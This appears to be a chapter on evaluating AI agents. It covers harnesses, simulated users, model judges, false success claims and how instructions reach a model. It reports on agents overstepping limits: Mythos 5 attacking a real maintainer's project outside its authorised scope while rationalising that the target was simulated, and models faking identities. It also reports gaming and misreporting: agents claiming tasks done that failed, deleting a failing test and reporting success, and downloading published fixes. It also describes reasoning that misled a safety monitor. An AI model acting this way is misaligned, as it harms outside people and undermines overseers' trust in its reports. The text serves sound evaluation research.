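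The AISI incident shows how a summary can preserve a mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the summary from that run with private details removed. The summary referred to the real people as "personas". It also described the maintainer as an AI agent, based on a file named CLAUDE.md in the project. Such a file holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, and many human programmers keep one. The full history would have shown the observation and the guess as separate steps, but the summary made the guess look like an established fact.

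The way Anthropic asked also affected the answer. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally and 27% of the time when assured that operators would not read the reply. When it acknowledged possible harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the concession and asserted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its activity in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the chance that its target was real from 5% to 2% or less without any new evidence about the target, calling the original figure "a lazy hedge".

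By contrast, when Anthropic suggested to the internal research model that it had been explaining away inconvenient evidence, the model conceded at least part of the point in every answer. In 28% of answers, it reversed its earlier conclusion and said the internet was real.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When Anthropic questioned it at points throughout its attack, it correctly answered 89% of the time that its target was a real company, but 75% of the time it also answered that it had permission to access the system. When Anthropic then asked who had granted that permission, it answered in every sample that nobody had. The information it needed was already in its context, but it hadn't checked who had granted permission before Anthropic asked.

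### Correct answers and harmful actions

Järviniemi and colleagues examined what happens when the model's answers are right, unlike those discussed so far. They rebuilt the AISI incident as a simulation, starting from the compaction summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They replaced "personas" with "people" and added up to 16 clarifications. In some, they noted that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, or that the model had found the project only through a keyword search. In others, they stated outright that the maintainers were outside the authorised targets and that the attack would have consequences for real people.

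The researchers had the model continue its task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another model invented realistic tool results. Separately, they used the same summaries to ask the model direct questions about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise. They ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16, for a total of 225 runs per model.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, however many clarifications it had, including all 25 runs with 16. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it usually stopped, but it still continued in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate of continuing could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The researchers point out that such a prohibition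 would normally appear in the system prompt or the user's message, so this result doesn't show how the model would treat one placed there.

"Continuing" was defined broadly and included preparing an attack as well as attempting one. The answers and the actions also came from separate samples, so a model that attacked had not said in the same sample that attacking was harmful. This separation matters less for Mythos 5 than it might seem, because Mythos 5 attacked in every run and mostly answered that the attack was harmful. The attacks therefore can't all have come from a minority of samples in which it misjudged the situation.

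Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never attacked, though its reasoning more often raised the possibility that it was being tested. The gap between the models' answers and their actions also depended on the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but was slight at most for the other models. Apparently, a model can judge that an attack would hurt someone without having decided whether this particular person exists.

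One likely reason for the gap is that the question prompts the model to consider real-world harm and the task does not. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with attacks contained any explicit reasoning about such harm. In the rest, the model may never have considered it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they had no access to the details of its training and could not test this.

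The same study contains a cleaner version of Anthropic's experiment on acknowledgement over time. Using the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the summary at the start stated the opposite. New evidence probably does not explain the change. Another model, Opus 5, reviewed the tool results without seeing Mythos 5's reasoning and judged that the results pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, were neutral in six, and supported a link in one.

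Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, such as citing the CLAUDE.md file, or reasoning that an exercise must have a solution and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it. Sometimes the model took the year 2026 on the system clock as a sign of a fake world, although its developer had released it in 2026. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers take this as a sign of motivated reasoning, in which the wish to finish the task shapes the conclusion. But this pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and arguments for a false conclusion are more likely to be invalid. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 made these arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, which suggests that the cause was not a lack of ability.

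To see whether the behaviour was limited to one incident, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated security exercises. Each exercise began with a compaction message about earlier failed attempts. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. Anthropic built a similar test, and four models were tested on both.

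| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: took any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 was the worst in both tests, but the other figures differ widely. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, including faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. The threshold alone can make a large difference. In AISI's test, Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of runs, more than three times as often as it tried to deliver code. Many of its runs also ended early because they filled the model's context, which may have lowered its rates.

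These runs were simulations, so models that said so were right. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, while Mythos 5 did so in fewer than 10%. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in these runs may therefore be a poor guide to how it would act on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because models in the real incidents said the same and were wrong.

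### What question-and-answer safety tests can miss

A question-based safety test usually asks a model whether some action is acceptable and grades the answer. The shop could test its refund agent this way by asking, "May you issue a refund while the identity check is still pending?" A correct answer would show that the model can apply the rule when someone draws attention to it. The Mythos 5 results give two reasons the model might still issue the refund during a run. Its view of the situation may change as the run goes on, or it may keep the right view and act against it.

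Asking the question at step 8 of a recorded refund run, rather than in a fresh conversation, would help with the first problem, because the model's answer would probably show it if the history had led the model to treat the customer as verified. It would not help with the second, because AISI's questions came with the relevant history and Mythos 5 still mostly answered them correctly in situations where it went on to attack. The evaluator has to let the run continue without asking to find out what the model does.

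The question can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. A refund agent that has just explained why the code matters may go back and ask for it, when it would otherwise have sent the money. An evaluator can avoid this by asking in a copy of the run and letting the original continue, as AISI did. The answers still help with diagnosis. If the agent answers correctly but pays anyway, teaching it the rule again is unlikely to solve the problem.

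Interactive tests can also miss misbehaviour if they don't create the situation that leads to it. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged its behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and better than that of most earlier Claude models, though it noted that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to reach a user's goals. The checks included simulated runs with tools, but none gave the model an exercise with no permitted solution in an environment that showed some signs of being real and others of being simulated. In its later review, Anthropic conceded that its audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and it has since added such an exercise to its pre-release tests.

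The model's account of its situation can also mislead a grader. Anthropic ran a monitor based on Opus 4.8 over the recorded incidents. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, tool calls and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning can also make a monitor miss harm. The monitor flagged the internal research model's run only because that model had written about the harm it was causing, which was hard to see from the actions alone. An evaluator who grades trajectories with another model can run that grader both with and without the reasoning and read the cases where the two verdicts differ.

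## Running and scoring an interactive test

An interactive test requires an environment for the agent to act in, a harness, a rule for ending each run, a way to score it and, usually, a simulated user. Changing any of these can raise or lower the same model's score.

### The environment

The environment consists of the files, databases and tools the agent works with, and it is often faulty. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs and used language models to search the logs for problems. On three of the benchmarks, they looked for obstacles such as crashing browsers and missing files. Agents had met at least one in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. The scores don't show these obstacles, which need not have caused the failures because agents can often work around them.

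An environment can also make a task too easy. In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), coding agents had web access while they fixed bugs from SWE-bench Verified. In 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published fix. Liu and Han discarded these runs and cut off the agents' network access.

Live websites also make tests hard to repeat because their content changes. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, give the example of BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark. Another team that saved fixed copies of the pages found that many of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible. Saved pages make a test repeatable, but they don't test whether an agent can cope with changing pages, as it must in real use.

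Tools usually work more reliably in a test than in a business. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks, randomly made up to 60% of calls to simulated services fail or stall. The share of tasks a model passed at least once in three attempts hardly changed, but the share it passed all three times fell by as much as 24 percentage points.

### The simulated user

Another language model usually plays the user, and how it behaves can determine which mistakes the test finds. Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AgenTest*, using the airline, retail and telecom agents of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Their software extracts business rules from an agent's system prompt and tool definitions, and adds others that are normal in the industry according to a language model. It then splits each rule into the situations the rule covers and builds a test for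 each situation.

In the first round, a cooperative simulated user stated its request plainly, answered questions and confirmed when asked. Agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke 6 rules in 504 runs. In two further rounds, the user followed strategies such as consenting before the agent had listed the details, or asking to change somebody else's booking, and the total rose to 89. Some of the increase came from tripling the number of runs, but the share of runs with a violation also rose, from 1.2% to about 11% in the later rounds. Choosing the strategies at random instead of by past success worked nearly as well, with 84 rules broken.

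These strategies are designed to expose failures, so the 11% figure is not an estimate of what ordinary customers would experience. But they do show that passing with a cooperative user can be weak evidence of how an agent will do with other users. In the refund example, the agent would have passed if the customer had read out the code at step 4, as a cooperative one would, but it failed because the customer's phone was in another room.

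An evaluator can search for such moments systematically. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) builds a map of an agent's usual workflow from recorded conversations, then changes one user action at a point where the agent should run a check. For example, the customer might be unable to supply the code.

Simulated users also make mistakes. Quan and colleagues compared their software with an older tool, IntellAgent, whose simulated user sometimes included its private reasoning in its messages, which revealed what the test was checking. They excluded those conversations.

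A model that plays the user and judges the result may also favour models from its own family. In Claw-Eval's 38 dialogue tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 filled both roles and was also one of the models under test. Ye and colleagues reran three of the models with GPT-5.4 and then Gemini 3.1 Pro as user and judge. Opus 4.6 came first each time, by 2.6 points with Claude in those roles, 2.6 with GPT-5.4 and 5.3 with Gemini, so there was no sign that it had benefited from a Claude user and judge. Simulated users can still behave unlike real customers, even when they agree with one another.

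### The harness and the stopping rule

The harness often includes the stopping rule, as in the definition in *MedicalHarness* (2026), and this rule can greatly affect the score. In the tests with changing requests, GPT 5.1 scored zero on bug fixing because of a limit on tool calls.

Liu and Han found a less obvious difference between Claude Code and OpenCode, two harnesses for coding agents. Both limit the length of a single model response, but when Qwen3.8-27B reached the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue and OpenCode did not. On a set of 445 tasks, 34 OpenCode trials ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. With this model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. After Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 trials. This is consistent with the limit contributing to OpenCode's lower score, but the increase could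 be due to chance.

Small details of the software can have similar effects. Zhu, Sun and colleagues point out that if a model writes a tool call with a stray comma, a strict harness counts the call as failed, while a tolerant one repairs it and continues.

Kapoor and colleagues found two harness faults unrelated to the models' ability. One harness for τ-bench included examples from the benchmark itself, which gave away some of the answers, so the researchers dropped its results. In another benchmark, the agent had task instructions to return a blank if it couldn't find the answer, but harness instructions to return an answer and mark it as failed. It could not follow both, and some models lost points for returning an explanation.

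### What the final state can hide

If the refund agent issues a refund and the customer then passes the identity check, the shop's database ends up the same as if the agent had checked first, unless the database records the time of each event.

Quan and colleagues measured how often a broken rule can't be detected from the final state. For every run in which an agent broke a rule, two of them judged whether the final database could have come from a run that followed all the rules. It could have in 60% of these runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 59% with Qwen-3.8-Flash. In about 40% of the runs, the agent had not changed the database. In the rest, it had written something that a correct run could also have written, for example after acting without the customer's explicit yes.

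The 60% is a share of the runs with a violation, which were only 7.7% of all runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It also depends on what counts as a rule. About half of the broken rules on that model, and over a third on Qwen-3.8-Flash, appeared in neither the system prompt nor the tool definitions. For example, one was that customers may change only their own bookings. A business would want the agent to follow this rule, but breaking it is not a failure to follow instructions. The refund mistake belongs to a different group, in which the agent acts before a required check or confirmation. All the violations in that group, 12 on one model and 25 on the other, broke rules that the agent had in writing.

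*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites a study by Cao and colleagues that found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs τ-bench had scored as successes.

### Checking the order of tool calls

A program can check the sequence of events in a trajectory, but the evaluator has to decide exactly what must come first. The table below applies three scoring rules to five hypothetical refund runs. In each run, the customer's order qualifies for a refund.

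| What happened | Final database | Some identity-check call came before the refund | A successful check of the order's owner came before the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer passes the check, agent pays | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Agent pays, customer then passes the check | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Agent starts the check, pays without the code | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Customer passes the check, agent pays for a neighbour's order at her request | Pass | Pass | Fail |
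| A human colleague checks the customer and hands over the chat, agent pays | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The rule in the last column requires that, for every refund at step $j$, the order's owner passed the check at an earlier step $i<j$. It catches all three violations. It also fails the last run, although nobody did anything wrong, because the colleague's check left no tool call in the trajectory. An evaluator who anticipates this case can fix it by recording the handover as an event.

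Quan and colleagues compared how often different scoring methods produce false alarms. They manually reviewed the violations that four testing tools reported for the DeepSeek agents.

| Tool | How it scores a run | Reported | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTest | Code for tool calls and records, a model for conversation | 195 | 161 (82.6%) |
| IntellAgent | A model judge | 200 | 93 (46.5%) |
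| τ²-bench | Final database and a few required actions | 28 | 7 (25.0%) |
| MANTRA | Code that checks the sequence of tool calls | 281 | 16 (5.7%) |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods. τ²-bench reports failed tasks, and an agent can fail a task without breaking any rule. Agents in MANTRA's harness were told to finish without asking for confirmation, which conflicts with the shops' policies, so the reviewers counted neither asking nor failing to ask as a violation. That probably explains part of MANTRA's very low figure. The reviewers also built AgenTest.

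The table is better evidence that any scorer needs checking against human judgement. AgenTest's scorer matched the reviewers on 1,476 of 1,512 runs. Of the 36 disagreements, 34 were false alarms, so it seems to have missed only two violations. In the first round, 85% of its checks were fixed rules about tool calls and records that needed no model.

### Model judges

Some rules can't be written as code. For example, whether a customer agreed to a charge may depend on the wording of several messages. Evaluators often give such questions to a model judge, which reads the trajectory and returns a verdict.

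Ye and colleagues tested whether a model judge could replace code for checking safety rules. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the full transcript of each run, including every tool call, and the source code of their own grader. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the grader had found, and 15 of 118 failures to recover from tool errors. It sometimes excused what the agent had done. When they added the services' logs, the judge missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms.

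The judge had the trajectory, so this result is evidence about using a model to apply a rule that a few lines of code can apply exactly. Ye and colleagues instead present it as evidence against grading without the trajectory. With only 27 violations, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 63%.

Advani studied false success, where an agent tells the user that it has completed a task but the records show otherwise. He had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge whether agents on τ²-bench had completed their tasks. He scored the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best combination of model and prompt reached 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help.

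The judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. They rated runs that ended with a confident claim as more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of what had happened. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. But its AUROC fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, so it had learned the vocabulary of one business rather than a general sign of false claims.

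Advani also reports that when each method flags 10% of runs for review, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge because the precision figures imply that nearly half of the runs it scored were false successes, compared with about 7% of the runs the classifier scored. A perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs could catch only a little over a fifth of the false successes. The AUROC figures are a sounder basis for preferring the classifier because they don't depend on the proportion of false successes.

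All five judges are now old models, and a current one would probably do better. For the refund agent, it is still safer to have code check the database for the refund and to use the judge only for questions about the conversation.

### How common false success is

Across 9,876 runs of eight models in Advani's data, agents failed 1,730 times, and in 616 of those failures the agent claimed success in its last message. These false claims occurred in 36% of failures and 6% of all runs. The share of failures with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to infer in its written reasoning that an action must have worked instead of checking.

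Advani found the claims by searching the last message for phrases such as "successfully" and "all set". This kind of search can miscount a true claim as false when the agent took the wrong action, such as a cancellation that the policy forbids, and reported it accurately. Human labels matched the search results on 91.5% of 200 failed runs. That agreement makes the problem less of a concern if the reviewers compared the claims with the tool calls.

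False success made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% of those in telecom. In telecom, the simulated customer operates a phone and can see whether the repair has worked, which may discourage false claims of success. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain with 15 cases.

The figure from real use is lower, but it covers a narrower behaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study by the research organisation Transluce of about 8,600 real coding sessions. A model judge checked for overselling, meaning that the agent presented its work as more complete or better tested than it was. In one session, an agent deleted a failing test it had not managed to convert, then reported that the tests had been converted. Zhang counted a case as severe if it was blatant and persistent,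 or if it had serious consequences.

The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions. The headline rate of around 2% describes only the public sessions, and the combined rate is about 1.1%. Zhang's team had tuned the judge to avoid false alarms in severe cases, so it may have missed some real ones. These rates can't be compared directly with Advani's 6%, which counts every false claim of completion, severe or not.

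Final-state checks are good at catching false claims of success, such as a refund that the agent says it made but that is missing from the database. They often miss a skipped identity check, because the refund still appears in the database. A shop that worries about both failures also needs to check the steps the agent took.

### Rules that are hard to score

Evaluators can easily test only the rules that are simple to check. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) compared a GPT-4o agent's conversations with its whole system prompt, including instructions about manner. The agent helped young adults reflect on their careers. The researchers classified all 17,930 turns from two studies, 9,317 by the agent and the rest by participants.

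In the larger study, the prompt told the agent to keep replies to one or two sentences, and 72% of replies did. A scripted ending appeared in 98% of sessions. The prompt also told the agent not to be overly agreeable, but the agent praised or reassured the participant in 52% of its turns, or about a third if brief openers such as "Great" are excluded. The prompt asked for gently challenging questions, but the agent raised a doubt of its own in 1.2% of turns, and more than half of the participants never saw it do so.

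Only 1.2% of turns contained a challenge, or about one challenge in every five or six sessions, which is hard to reconcile with the instruction. The other 98.8% of turns can't all be counted as failures, because the prompt did not ask for a challenge in every turn. In the smaller study, whose prompt never mentioned challenge, the rate was 1.1%. The instruction seems to have made almost no difference, although the participants also changed between the studies.

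Nepal and colleagues conclude that every rule the agent followed was one that somebody could check. But the agent also broke some rules that were easy to check. The smaller study's prompt told it to ask one question at a time, yet it asked for several answers at once in 39% of turns, about as often as in the larger study, where the prompt had no such rule. The smaller study's prompt also required at least 15 responses from the participant, and only 7% of sessions reached that number. A program can count violations of both rules, so an evaluator can at least detect them.

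Compliance also declined within a session. Early on, 82% of replies kept to the length limit, but after the fifteenth turn only 62% did. A single-shot test of the same rule would have measured close to 82%.

The study offers a practical way to use models to judge whether an agent follows rules about manner. Two people independently labelled 100 of the agent's turns, and the researchers accepted a model as a judge of each type of behaviour only if it agreed with the two people nearly as well as they agreed with each other. The two people agreed poorly on challenge, partly because it was so rare. Its definition was also difficult, which limits how reliable any judge applying it can be. GPT-4o is an old model, so the rates may not carry over to current ones.

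### How much of the score belongs to the harness

Critics of interactive tests argue that a score describes the model and its harness together and can't be credited to either alone. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks. The gap between a model's scores with its best and worst harnesses was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and 39.2 points for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B.

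Yao, Tan and colleagues ran each combination once, so chance accounts for part of these gaps. Liu and Han cite a coding agent whose scores had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points across repeated runs, even though the agent was unchanged. If scores varied that much here, the best and worst of seven equally good harnesses would still differ by about 4 points on average. Chance could therefore explain much of a 5-point gap but almost none of a 39-point gap.

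Chance affects scores more when a test has fewer tasks. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness lowered GPT-4o's score on a set of 15 τ-bench tasks by 27 points, or four tasks. Repeating one test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed raised its score by 13 points, or two tasks.

Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs to measure how much results varied by chance. They counted how many of 45 hard coding tasks switched between pass and fail from one run to another. The median was 13% when they repeated a run unchanged, 13% when they changed the harness and 26% when they changed the model. On the larger set of tasks, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were almost certainly smaller than 5 points.

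There were exceptions in both directions. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, and 14 points ahead of one rival with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. In Harness-Bench, however, OpenCode was the best of seven harnesses for Qwen3.8-27B, so the kind of task evidently matters too, or some setting that differed between the two studies. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, also found that neither of two harnesses was better for every model.

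These studies mostly measure task success, but *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) measured compliance with banking conduct rules in 156 cases, using four models and five harnesses. Averaged over the models, compliance ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across harnesses. But qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant of the four models when the harness included a reviewer, at 93.6% of cases, and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy itself, at 82.1%. Another model showed no detectable difference between harnesses. This suggests that the shop should test whether its agent follows the refund rule in the harness the shop will use, particularly if the agent has to look up the policy in that harness.

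Someone comparing models rather than products might run them all in the same harness, as Zhu, Sun and colleagues recommend. A shared harness makes the comparison repeatable, but it can still suit one model better than another. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran τ-bench's retail tasks in a common harness, and GPT-4o scored 28.7%, compared with 61.2% in the benchmark's own report. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 rose from 20.0% to 55.7%. *UniACE* suggests that GPT-4o's wordier outputs delayed its tool calls or broke the expected format. The new ranking seems unlikely to reflect the two models' ability to serve customers.

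### Cost and rare failures

Interactive tests are also expensive. The 21,730 runs of the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. Evaluating one model cost an average of $13 on the cheapest benchmark and more than $450 on the most expensive, which tests agents on live websites. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of that benchmark because they expected testing it to cost about $20,000. These are 2025 prices. Prices per token can fall quickly, but newer agents work for longer.

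The cost matters most for rare failures. If an agent breaks a rule in none of $n$ independent runs, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 clean runs, the refund agent could still be paying unverified customers up to 3% of the time. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, the shop would need 3,000 clean runs, which would cost about $5,500 at the leaderboard's average price. Simulating users with awkward strategies makes violations more frequent and so easier to find, but the results no longer estimate how often violations would occur with ordinary customers.

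### Models that recognise the test

A model may behave differently because it suspects a test. For example, Opus 5.5 may have had a clean record in AISI's simulated exercises because its training made it more careful with other people's systems, or because it suspected a test.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. Mythos 5 attacked real systems while describing them as part of a simulation, so a model that believes its targets are fictional may do things it would otherwise avoid. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the true rate of harm is higher than the measured rate.

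Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't is only a weak check on whether suspecting a test changes its behavior, because the runs may differ in other ways and a model can suspect a test without writing it down. A better experiment keeps the task the same and removes signs that it is artificial, such as implausible names or tool results that contradict each other. If the model then behaves worse, its earlier restraint depended at least partly on those signs.

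Single-shot tests have this problem too. A bare question about whether an agent may pay an unverified customer looks more like a test than most simulated conversations do. Real sessions avoid most of the problem, which is one reason Zhang gives for studying them. But nobody has arranged the situation of interest or recorded the right answer, so the evaluator has to wait for the situation to occur and then rely on a judge.

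### When a single-shot test is better

A single-shot test is better when the evaluator already knows the situation and wants to measure one decision in it precisely. Suppose the shop rewrites a sentence about the 30-day return period and wants to know whether the model now explains the period correctly more often. The shop would need about 6,700 replies with each version of the sentence to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 5% to 4%. Single replies are cheap, but that many full runs at $1.84 each would cost more than $12,000 per version, and differences between the simulated conversations would add noise unrelated to the sentence.

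The same model can give slightly different outputs when different software runs it. Zhu, Sun and colleagues note that this is largely tolerable in single replies, but that in an agent one small difference can lead to a different tool call and then to an entirely different run. A team changing its server software can first compare single replies to identical prompts, where a difference can't grow over later steps.

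Single-shot tests are also useful after an interactive test has found a problem. Whenever the shop changes the model, it can rerun several hundred prompts that end with a customer who can't supply the code. This measures how often the agent wrongly pays at that point, but only full runs can show how often the agent reaches it.

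## The path an instruction takes to the model

All these tests depend on the model having received the refund rule. But any software between the rule's file and the model can drop, move or duplicate the rule, or add text that contradicts it, often without an error message.

Suppose the shop keeps the rule "verify identity before any refund" in a text file in the agent's project folder, as users of coding agents commonly do with instructions. The table lists the stages the rule may pass through. Many deployments skip some of them, and a long run can go through compaction many times.

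| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| File loading | Instruction files on disk | The text of the files the harness found |
| Prompt assembly | That text, built-in instructions, tool definitions and settings | A list of messages, each with a role such as "system" or "user" |
| Client library | The message list and the developer's settings | A request to a model provider |
| Proxy | The request | The same request in another provider's format |
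| Provider | The request | The message list, sometimes with extra text |
| Chat template | The message list | A single sequence of tokens |
| Truncation or compaction | A conversation near the length limit | The conversation without its oldest part, or with a summary in its place |
| Hand-over to a sub-agent | A task description from the main model | A new, separate context |

### Loading the file

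Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md files from the folder where it starts and from every folder above it. According to Anthropic's documentation, it joins these files and delivers them as a user message after the system prompt, so the shop's rule is not part of the system prompt.

Claude Code loads a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder only after the agent has read or edited a file there. If the rule were in a subfolder called "refunds", an agent that only called the refund tool would never receive it. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md, which other coding agents use, only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the starting folder or above. An employee who adds a CLAUDE.local.md there for private notes therefore stops the shared rules in AGENTS.md from loading on her own machine, while her colleagues' agents still receive them.

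Instructions can also be lost when files are too long. Claude Code skips a CLAUDE.md larger than 4 MiB. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes a much lower limit for Codex, which joins instruction files from the top folder down and stops adding them once they total 32 KiB, or roughly 32,000 characters of English. The files closest to the current work come last, so the most specific rules are dropped first. Codex also takes at most one file from each folder. If a folder contains an AGENTS.override.md, Codex ignores the AGENTS.md beside it, although people can still see the rules there.

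Claude Code can import another agent's instructions by copying them once into CLAUDE.md. If someone later changes the original, Claude Code keeps loading the old copy. If a setting loads both files, the model receives both versions, and Anthropic warns that it may follow either one.

Both programs can list the files they loaded, and Claude Code shows a notice for some files it could not load. But neither has a record of the rules the shop expects, so an agent without the refund rule starts up normally.

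### Assembling the prompt

The harness next combines the files with its own instructions, and the resulting text is rarely fixed. *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) explains that programs assemble system prompts from many parts, using conditions to determine which to include. Two users of the same program can therefore run the same model with different instructions.

The harness's text can also contradict the rule. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code adds guidance on matters such as saving code changes, which may conflict with a project's rules. Kapoor and colleagues found that a benchmark and its harness gave an agent incompatible instructions about missing answers. Such conflicts produce no error because the request is still valid.

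Users may not be able to see the finished prompt. Zechner (2025) found that the session files Claude Code saved to disk left out the system prompt and tool definitions. Searching those files could not show whether an instruction in the system prompt had reached the model.

### The client library

Developers who build their own agents usually send requests through a client library, whose defaults may differ from those of the finished product. Anthropic's library based on Claude Code, for example, uses a minimal system prompt unless the developer chooses another. The minimal prompt explains how to call tools but omits the rest of Claude Code's prompt, including its security and safety instructions. According to Anthropic's documentation, the command-line version uses the full prompt by default.

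If the shop tested its agent on the command line and then deployed it through the library, the same model would run with different standing instructions. Both versions would work, so the shop would have no error to investigate.

### Proxies that move instructions

A company that uses several providers often sends its requests through a proxy, which translates them into each provider's format. In July 2026, one such proxy, LiteLLM, began moving system messages to a different place in Claude Code conversations. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes how this happened.

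In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 became the first Claude model to accept system messages in the middle of a conversation, and Claude Code began sending them the same day. On Invoke, one of Amazon's interfaces to Claude, older models rejected requests containing them with an error. Claude Code used the version number in a model's name to determine which features it supported. But some companies used custom names, such as "bedrock-claude", and Claude Code treated those models as supporting the newest features.

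One customer stopped the errors by moving every system message to a separate field ahead of the conversation. LiteLLM adopted this change on July 4 and applied it to all models, including newer ones that did not need it. This raised costs because the provider charges about a tenth of the normal price for the opening part of a request that matches an earlier one. Claude Code added a system message about every three turns, and LiteLLM put each one near the beginning, so the conversation after it no longer matched. For the customers who reported the problem, the share of text that qualified for the discount fell from roughly 90% to 25–45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled. LiteLLM released a fix on July 10.

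Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer state that the fault affected cost but not correctness, because the replies were still correct. They do not describe comparing the model's behaviour with and without the move, and moving an instruction can change its meaning. If the shop's harness inserted the message "this customer has failed the identity check" halfway through a conversation, its position would show whether the failure came before or after a successful check. Moving the message to the top of the conversation would remove that information.

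Before the release, the team tested the change with single requests and confirmed that the error disappeared. A single request has no earlier request to match, so this test could not reveal the extra cost. The change replaced a visible error with a fault that customers could find only in their bills and usage figures.

### Text that the provider adds

The provider may add its own instructions. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a February 2026 forum post, describes a scheduling test whose search results all came from one fixed date, so the developer's system prompt told the model to behave as though it were February 6, 2026. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash gave that date when asked. GPT-5 mini answered February 12 and explained that a system message with this date overrode the developer's instruction.

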